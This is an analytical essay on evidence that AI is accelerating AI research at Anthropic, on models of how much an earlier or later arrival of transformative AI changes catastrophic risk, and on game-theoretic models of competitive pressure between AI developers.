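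METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in a year as it would previously have made in nearly two.

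METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Crediting AI with 80% of the whole year's gain would therefore be a mistake.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The evidence from public models alone is weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that it could be read as showing one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace, but he argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had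 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The acceleration may have been under way by the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why ten times the labour gives twice the progress

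Doubling a company's progress takes far more than doubling its researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's figure to estimate how much labour AI must be adding. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose growth in computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms, so algorithms have to improve three times as fast. They have to improve 2.5 times as fast if computing power used to contribute only half as much as they did. She uses a range of two to three to allow for some uncertainty.

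Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, which gives the square-root rule described above. Tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power then takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour over time. Her final estimate is about ten times the labour, though she calls it very uncertain. This estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

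Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, observed that this doesn't amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, a researcher's total output more than doubled in every economic model he tried. The gap between two and eight shows how far off a date estimate can be if it assumes that research output grew as much as one measure of productivity.

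### One company's pace and the world's date

Even if Anthropic's research doubled in speed, the arrival date of transformative AI moved by less than Anthropic's gain. One reason is that Anthropic used part of the gain to catch up. Suppose a developer starts six months behind the leader and works at twice the leader's pace for a year. It makes 12 extra months of progress, but the first six only close the gap, so the best model in the world ends the year six months ahead of where the leader alone would have taken it.

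Something like this may have happened. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that frontier progress had already roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. OpenAI was responsible for that change, and Anthropic's models did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up about twofold once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did. METR's judgment that AI is the main cause today counts against this, but the reasons for that judgment are redacted.

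Progress on benchmarks may also exceed progress towards transformative AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability in real work inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolations from benchmark scores gave tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data did, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that real task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. It is therefore risky to assume that an extra year of progress on benchmarks brings the date forward by a year. The findings don't refute METR, which limited its claim to well-specified tasks and had other evidence from inside Anthropic.

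The estimate also falls, to a speed-up of 1.4 times, when METR includes models from all developers, Bot Mutiny reports. METR said the gap might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 1.4 is about right for the frontier as a whole, a year at that pace put the best models roughly five months ahead of the old trend, compared with about eleven months for Anthropic measured against its own past.

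Anthropic isn't responsible for all five months, since OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research and would have done so without Anthropic. Its contribution could grow if the methods behind its speed-up spread to other developers, which Anthropic said the redactions were meant to prevent. METR compared Anthropic in 2026 with Anthropic a year or two earlier, not with a world without the company, so METR's figures can't show how far Anthropic moved the date worldwide.

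## Judging what an earlier or later date is worth

Christiano and Habryka measured ChatGPT's effect on the date in weeks, but a week is worth more at some stages of AI development than at others. In 2018, an extra week would have given a few safety researchers more time with weak models. Shortly before the most dangerous systems exist, it would give many more people time to study early versions of those systems, with AI to help them. Christiano used this difference to defend his own work. He thought that bringing the public's sudden interest in AI forward by a week did no major harm, because so little work to reduce the risk was done in any week of 2018, and that it might even have helped.

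Whether he is right depends on what makes safety work grow. Suppose 100 people work on safety today, 1,000 will do so by the time dangerous systems arrive, and some action brings every later stage of AI forward by a month. If people join the field because new models impress or frighten them, they will also join a month sooner, and the world loses only a month of work by 100 people. But if the field grows regardless of AI progress, as students graduate and governments pass laws, it will have a month less to prepare for dangerous systems, and the world loses a month of work by about 1,000 people. Both kinds of growth probably matter, since alarm can raise funding quickly but training researchers takes longer. Losing a month early therefore does less harm than losing one late, but more harm than one would estimate from a 2018 headcount.

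### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that slowing AI early on gains less time than it seems, because it creates an overhang. If developers hadn't used RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, then rushed to catch up when they realised their mistake. Slower growth in spending would have had a similar result. He would rather see transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, since a developer already spending $10 billion has less room to increase its spending suddenly. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF.

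Suppose that holding back a technique keeps AI at an early stage for six extra months, but investors then catch up so quickly that transformative AI arrives only one month later than it otherwise would have. The world gains six early months and loses five late ones. This helps only if an early month is worth more than five sixths of a late one, but Christiano thinks the great majority of useful safety work will happen late, with systems much closer to being dangerous.

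Stein-Perlman accepted part of this reasoning. He agreed that spending had plenty of room to rise suddenly, since the final training run for a leading language model in April 2023 cost about $40 million, a tiny sum for technology companies worth about $1 trillion. He also agreed that getting more capable models sooner would be good if it didn't change when dangerous AI arrived, because people would have longer to learn from them. But he objected that raising capabilities today generally does bring that date forward. He added that nobody has a great model of what drives AI progress in the long run.

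The two views are compatible if later progress makes up most of the lost time but not all of it. How much it makes up probably depends on what was delayed. Investors who learn late that language models work can still invest large sums, so a delay in their enthusiasm is fairly easy to make up. But a developer can't buy chips that no factory has made, and Stein-Perlman doubted that a lab could simply decide to spend $1 billion on computing power. The overhang argument is therefore a better defence of ChatGPT, which mainly showed people what AI could already do, than of work that added new techniques or led to new chip factories.

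### Gan's model of the takeoff period

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates what a month is worth during the takeoff period. The paper is mainly about rivalry between developers, but its model can also be used to study delay alone.

Capability runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at its end. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power used for capability research, and a model at the end of takeoff makes research ten times as productive as a model at the start does. Total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, developers use half of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Takeoff then lasts 18 months, with capability reaching the halfway point after about 15.

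Danger comes from two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it builds up with every month spent at that level. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, so it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. If *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, *v* is the speed of progress and *s* is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard is

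(*h* + *kv*)e⁻ˢ.

Safety research adds 0.086 to *s* each month, so a year of it cuts the hazard of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. At full speed, *H* is 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of the takeoff.

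Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but the world also lives longer with each dangerous model. At full speed, one extra month of takeoff removes about 0.108 of cumulative hazard through learning and adds about 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan calls the difference the value of a month, which is 0.083 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The extra month lowers the cumulative hazard, *H*, from 1.39 to 1.30, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 73%, not by 8.3 percentage points.

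Larger delays follow the same pattern. These are Gan's results when every developer spends the same share of its computing power on capability research:

| Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 50% (full speed) | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22.1 months | 66% |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
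| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving research adds only about four months, because computing power keeps growing and a slower developer reaches each later stage with more of it.

Delay helps only because safety research works. If researchers learn nothing during the extra time, a month of delay has negative value at every speed, since slowing down prolongs exposure to risk. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, although the same limit lowers it to 47% in the table.

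### How much the value of a month depends on its inputs

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. Several, including the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. The group also judged that the probability would fall to 40% if outside assessors measured each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and sets the rate of safety learning so that the pause lowers the probability to 40%. The model therefore assumes that a year of delay can nearly halve the risk. It is useful for working out what follows from that assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

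A lower starting risk makes a month worth less. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the value of a month is 0.017, meaning that a month lowers the probability by about 1.3 percentage points. If it is 10%, the value is 0.0063, or about 0.6 points. Takeoff length also matters. If takeoff lasts nine months and the probability is still 75%, the same danger is concentrated in half the time, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk and the value of a month falls to about 0.046.

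The companion paper also examines when during takeoff an extra month is most valuable. If developers pause at the start and later resume exactly the same path, each month removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard, because the first models are not very dangerous and the knowledge gained protects against everything that follows. The value of an extra month falls as takeoff proceeds and becomes negative after month 15.9. By then the current model is so dangerous that another month with it adds more hazard than researchers could remove from what remains.

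This is compatible with Stein-Perlman's view that time is worth more near the end, because the start of Gan's takeoff period is already near the end by Stein-Perlman's standards. Later pauses also do better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. When safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. The pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the start. Neither change alone moves the best start that far.

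In Gan's model, a pause can also lower risk even when it creates an overhang. Suppose safety research achieves nothing and developers pause for 12 months at the start while computing power keeps growing, then use the extra computing power to move faster through the later levels. The pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the world spends less time with the most dangerous models. But this assumes that a step from one level to the next is equally dangerous however quickly developers take it. People who worry about overhangs usually think a fast jump is more dangerous, and if they are right, the pause could raise the risk.

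None of these figures applies directly to ChatGPT or RLHF. In Gan's model, the stock of safety knowledge starts at zero when takeoff begins, so anything learned earlier is left out. Multiplying ChatGPT's one to four weeks by two percentage points a month would be a mistake.

For a rough idea of how different the answer could be, also suppose that a month of safety work before takeoff produces a twentieth as much lasting knowledge as a month during it, and adds no danger. With Gan's other inputs, an early month then removes 0.006 of cumulative hazard, or about 0.15 percentage points of risk. Four weeks would remove about 0.14 points. The twentieth is a guess, and nobody has measured it, but every claim that early acceleration did little or much harm implicitly depends on some such number.

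### The case for an earlier date

A later date has drawbacks even if it makes AI safer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or more than 5 million a month, most of them from diseases or ageing that superintelligent AI might be able to cure. Such AI might also help to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Bostrom compares developing it to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

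In his simplest calculation, Bostrom assumes that people would live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is *x*, launching it now raises average life expectancy when 1,400(1 − *x*) is more than 40, which means when *x* is below about 97%. This compares launching immediately with never launching, and it treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Most people would be more cautious with the years they already have, and Bostrom's later models allow for that.

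It is more useful to calculate how long to wait. In Bostrom's first timing model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before launch, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in that risk is larger than the yearly chance of dying multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. The chance of success matters because people who die during the wait lose nothing if the launch would have killed them anyway. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about eight months. If it starts at 75%, the best wait is about 13 years at the same rate of decline, but about four and a half years if the risk halves every year, because researchers finish most of the work sooner.

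Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, a rate he chose to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. Fewer than 1% actually do, and most deaths will come later, as today's younger people grow old. The model therefore overstates how many people would miss the benefits if they came a year or two later.

If Gan's inputs are right, Bostrom's test favours slowing down takeoff even with the higher death rate. During a month of waiting, 0.21% of the population dies, but with a 75% risk of catastrophe only a quarter of that loss counts, or about 0.05 percentage points. The month lowers the risk by about two points, 40 times as much. If the risk is 25%, the loss is 0.16 points and the gain is 1.3. On these figures, someone who cares only about people alive today should still want the slowdown.

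For months before takeoff, the gains and losses are much closer. If an early month produces a twentieth as much knowledge, it gains 0.15 points and loses 0.05 when the risk is 75%, but gains only 0.09 and loses 0.16 when the risk is 25%. An early date effect can therefore be positive or negative within a plausible range of inputs.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion when he allows the speed of safety progress to vary. He expects moderate progress before AGI exists, very fast progress for some weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his cases, it is best to reach AGI sooner than the world otherwise would, then wait for months or a few years before releasing it fully.

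Delaying the launch of a finished AI system looks safer in Bostrom's model than in Gan's. Bostrom places the danger mainly at launch, so researchers can test the system in a laboratory first. In Gan's model, a powerful system adds danger every month it exists. If developers can't keep such a system contained, the safer time to stop is before they build it.

Bostrom's advice also depends on somebody slowing down at the end, and he puts current leads at only a few months. Past acceleration is only the first part of his plan, so anyone who cites his paper to defend that acceleration still needs a reason to expect the slowdown.

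Bostrom doesn't claim to have found the best date overall. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to consider future generations as well but left them for later work. In a discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse its narrow moral standpoint all things considered, though it might form part of a better view. Including future people can change the answer completely. If a good future would last a million years, a year's delay loses a millionth of it, and reducing the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points would make up for that.

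Delay can still be wrong on this wider view if other dangers threaten the same future. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AI against the risk of other catastrophes during the wait. It is best to launch AGI when another year of safety work would remove no more risk than another year of waiting would add. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few percent. Accepting a 75% risk would be rational only if the other dangers were enormous or safety research had stopped making progress.

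Some critics reject Bostrom's argument more firmly. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom considers it a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom argues that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait, but that holds only if they think the launch is likely enough to succeed.

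### The proposal to wait until 2040

The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a plan in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants a slowdown that each country can verify, with several companies in several countries advancing slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2040*, wants AI companies to disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

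80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the extra decade as time for solving alignment, spreading control of the technology more widely and keeping the process reversible. The economy would still roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would be in paid work. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the risks of AI if they want to enjoy the growth.

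At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die in those ten years. The delay would cause fewer deaths than that, because some of these people would die even if superintelligence arrived in 2030, and because the AI that the plan allows could itself improve medicine. Bostrom doubts that AI short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials, but he agrees that a medical breakthrough would justify a longer wait. His formula gives a wait of 13 years, longer than the plan's ten, for a 75% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Much of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project could therefore come from different estimates of the danger, even if both give the same weight to the lives of people now alive.

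They also differ on whether governments could carry out a long delay well. Bostrom warns that a pause might drive research underground or into military programmes, lead to a dangerous overhang, or become permanent. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may be less willing to pause when it matters. In response, the AI Futures Project proposes verification, which would make secret research harder. But an agreement strong enough to prevent cheating for ten years would also give its enforcers a great deal of power.

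Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection comes from the many critics who think superintelligence isn't coming soon and so see no reason to make large sacrifices to slow it down. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has doubled in speed makes that view harder to defend. If the critics were right, though, a slowdown now would mostly add early months, which are the least valuable.

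The plan adds most of its time late, when AI is already very capable, so its supporters don't have to believe that losing weeks to ChatGPT did much harm in itself. They have another reason to regret an earlier date: it gives governments less time to reach an agreement. Suppose negotiators are equally likely to finish in any month of a ten-year period, and takeoff begins during that period. Each month sooner that takeoff begins then lowers the chance of an agreement in time by 1 in 120. If an agreement would have cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 25%, each lost month adds about 0.2 percentage points to the risk, even if safety researchers would have learned nothing in that time.

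## Estimating how much an action raised competitive pressure

Extra time makes AI safer only if developers use it for safety work, and a developer with a rival close behind has less reason to do so. Competitive pressure is hard to observe directly, but in published models of AI races it depends on five things outsiders can at least partly see: the number of developers near the front, the gaps between them, the prize for being first, the hostility between rivals, and what each knows about the others' progress.

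People who accuse a company of fuelling the race seldom say which of these factors it changed, although one action can change several, with opposing effects on competitive pressure. Anthropic's founders added a rival when they left OpenAI. They may also have made the rivalry friendlier, by sharing safety methods, or more hostile, as Zarkesh believes. The models can be used to estimate roughly how large one change must be to outweigh another.

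### What a third competitor does to the risk

When every team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues can see every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on whether the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and keeps a safety level of *s*. To win, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also the probability that its AI would then work. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Overtaking doesn't pay if

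*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*, the limit on the leader's safety.

Adding a team narrows the gap. If capabilities range from 0 to 0.8, the average gap between the best two teams is 0.27 when there are two teams and 0.20 when there are three. With enmity at 1, the probability of disaster rises from 73% to 80%. But if the third team's arrival also halves enmity, each gap supports up to twice as much safety, and the probability falls to 61%. The formulas for all three of the model's information settings give these probabilities of disaster:

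| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 64% | 49% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 47% | 70% | 61% |

In the model, a new competitor can lower the risk if it reduces the enmity between teams enough. When every team's capability is public, adding a third team leaves the risk unchanged if enmity falls from 1 to 0.75. But the risk is lower, at 49%, with only two teams and an enmity of 0.5. Anyone who defends a new competitor because it made the others friendlier should therefore explain why nobody could have made them friendlier without competing. Nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies, so we can't use the model to tell whether Anthropic reduced it enough to offset the risk of adding another competitor.

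In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends the company on different grounds. He writes that it set out to show that a developer could be careful and still succeed commercially, so that companies would compete on safety in a "race to the top". This can't happen in the model, where safety always lowers a team's score. If customers pay more for safer systems, the penalty is smaller and the percentages in the table are too high. But Amodei also warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, so he doesn't seem to think customers' preferences are enough to prevent one.

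Most of the added risk in the table comes from teams learning their own capability, because weak teams then take more risks. Learning about rivals as well makes no difference at an enmity of 1. At 0.5 it lowers the risk, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can be more careful. A company that tells its rivals how far it has got may therefore make a less hostile race safer, though the race would have been safer still if no team had known its own capability or its rivals'.

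### More firms or richer firms

Safety-minded investors and founders have affected both the number of AI companies and the money each one has. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats these as separate changes. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows them down. Spreading the same total resources across more firms shifts spending towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

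When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Building AGI is then worth 70 − 90 = −20 to a firm that is certain to win. But if two rivals are already racing, a firm that stays out expects to lose 90. If it joins with a one-in-three chance of winning, it expects to lose about 67, provided that its joining doesn't add to the danger.

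Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources lower the risk when there are fewer firms than this, because the firms spend enough of them on safety, and raise it when there are more.

The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic divided a pool of talent between two firms, which raises the risk in this model. Anthropic's investors then brought in new money, which could have lowered the risk in a field with few competitors or raised it in a crowded one, whatever the investors intended. The critical number of competitors depends on how firms weigh winning against catastrophe, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the industry is above or below it.

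The effect of entry also depends on the type of entrant. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes in some environments, partly because private firms respond by being more careful. Anthropic's stated aims are also cautious, but it depends on customers and investors, so the result doesn't automatically apply to it.

### How much a rival speeds up takeoff

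Gan uses his takeoff model to estimate how strongly rivals affect each other. Each lab in the model always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety and chooses only how much to use for capability research. Pressure therefore makes labs move faster, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it lowers safety.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard. Gan calls the minimum reduction the lab's hurdle. For *N* identical labs it is

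*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The discount rate *r*, 0.25% a month, reflects a preference for earlier profits. It is multiplied by *N* because each lab contributes 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so a lab that slows down alone removes only 1/*N* as much hazard as a joint slowdown would. The rest of the hurdle comes from the contest to be the market leader. The prize share π is the fraction of the industry's final value that goes to the winner, and the contest sensitivity κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets π at a half for three labs and κ at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

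For three labs, the hurdle is 0.75% from the first term plus 7.5% from the contest, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the pace for all three, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because no lab would lose its place by waiting and the rule would take account of all the hazard. These are the results for different numbers of labs:

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
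|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the model, a third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk, but a fourth adds only six because labs then reach the most they can spend on research. If Anthropic is the third of three close rivals and nobody would have taken its place, the model implies that its presence does a lot of harm. If Meta or xAI would have become the third lab instead, removing Anthropic changes nothing, because all labs in the model are alike.

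Gan assumes in this table that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, the hurdle is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four. In that case, a fourth lab makes the others slow down slightly, but total risk still rises because one more lab is building dangerous systems.

The size of the advantage from a head start matters as much as the number of labs. If a head start helped half as much, three labs would use 8% of their computing power for research and the risk would be 49%, lower than for two labs with the original advantage. If it instead helped 9% more, the three labs would use 75% for research and the risk would be 79%. A product launch that convinces everyone that the leader will dominate the market could therefore raise pressure without adding a competitor.

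In Gan's model, that 9% increase also shortens takeoff from 18 months to just under 16, which causes the extra risk. Counting the four extra percentage points as pressure and the lost months as a date effect would count the same risk twice.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry?

Gan assumed that three competing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chose the contest sensitivity that produces that share. He didn't measure how much labs care about winning. The results for two and four labs depend on that choice of sensitivity. They show how strongly labs would respond to rivals if rivalry explains their speed, but they aren't evidence that it does.

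Even within the model, the share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on which cause one removes first. Three racing labs face a 75% risk, compared with 6% under a common rule. They go faster than the rule would allow because each wants to win and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to take full account of the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

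The results differ because the two causes reinforce each other. If a lab bears only a third of the danger from going faster, it needs only a third as much commercial gain to justify the extra speed.

If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when that change is made first and 20% when it is made second, for an average of 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, Gan can't reproduce the assumed speed with any contest, because labs would spend more than half of their computing power on research even if the prize went to a lab at random. Developers who think the danger is small may therefore be going fast mainly because they see little reason to wait. Critics who blame competition for a company's speed have a better case when its leaders say the danger is large.

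Gan also finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because its findings would speed up everyone. Bostrom worried that openness would bring more developers close to the front. Both can be right, because Gan's result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. If they publish late or keep their best methods secret, they still have a reason to race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same findings.

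### When danger makes developers stop

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a race does not calm down as the danger grows. A catastrophe harms every player, whoever causes it, so a player can't escape the danger by letting its rival go first. The risk therefore cancels out when each player decides how soon to deploy its system.

The danger doesn't cancel out if both sides can refuse to build. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* considers two rivals who each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get zero. A side that builds alone gains *W* if its AI is safe and loses *D* if it causes a catastrophe, which happens with probability *p*. Building alone is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, so a side whose rival holds back should also hold back if

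*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Below it, each side builds regardless of what the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will too, but builds if it expects the other to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

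Safety advocates could therefore reduce pressure by convincing leaders on both sides that the danger is above the threshold. They could also increase pressure by insisting that a rival will never stop, because two frightened sides still race if neither trusts the other. This strengthens Zarkesh's complaint about hawkish talk, since such talk can do harm even when the speaker is honest about the risks.

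In Gan's model, by contrast, a voluntary agreement to go slowly would collapse, because at a very slow pace, a lab that speeds up a little adds little danger and improves its chance of winning. In the stag hunt, a side can only build or not build, so breaking the agreement brings the whole danger at once. Real agreements probably allow many small violations, so the companies would need a way to check on each other.

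*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability rises above a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. If the risk of disaster is low, evenly matched firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown, and racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In some cases, the firms pause if they are only slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it, because the further above it they are, the less danger each additional advance adds.

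In such cases, an early push could have a lasting effect by carrying both firms past the point where they would have paused. Gan reports that a slowdown in the model is also harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues, in contrast, find that ignorance of capabilities is safest, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to each other. Firms that can respond have a reason to pause when they can see their rival pausing.

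### Competition can also make a company wait

A firm that fears a rival doesn't always rush. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. The first to release gains a larger share of the market. A release also reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Because the two systems are similar, each firm can learn something about its own system from the other's release.

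If private tests are reliable, the firms would be better off overall if both waited, but each may release early to avoid losing customers. If tests are unreliable, the firms may be better off overall if both release early and learn from the results, but each would prefer the other to take the risk, so competition leads to too few early releases. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, competing firms go from releasing too early to making too few early releases. When the danger is high enough, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

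Firms are more likely to release early when being first brings a larger advantage and when the two systems are more alike. Sometimes a firm would wait if its rival waited, but releases early because it expects the rival to release early. Choi and colleagues attribute such cases to a fear of missing out, a common explanation for the boom in AI investment.

The model is a better guide to chatbots than to superintelligence, because it assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before the system does further harm. It also concerns the timing of releases, not the speed of research. A company could delay a product to learn from a competitor's mistakes while hurrying to train its next AI system.

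### An experiment with people

Most of these models assume that developers calculate their best response to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired online participants as rival companies. In each round, both chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more right away. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency.

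Playing Unsafe also created a risk of losing everything. For participants who won or tied, the chance of this was the share of rounds they had played Unsafe multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. The researchers had registered in advance a comparison between the 60% and 90% groups. They expected the 90% group to be more careful but found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' attitudes to risk also did not predict how often they played Unsafe.

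The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that participants responded to their rivals. When two participants were evenly placed, the odds that one who had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the other had just played Unsafe. People who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to play it later.

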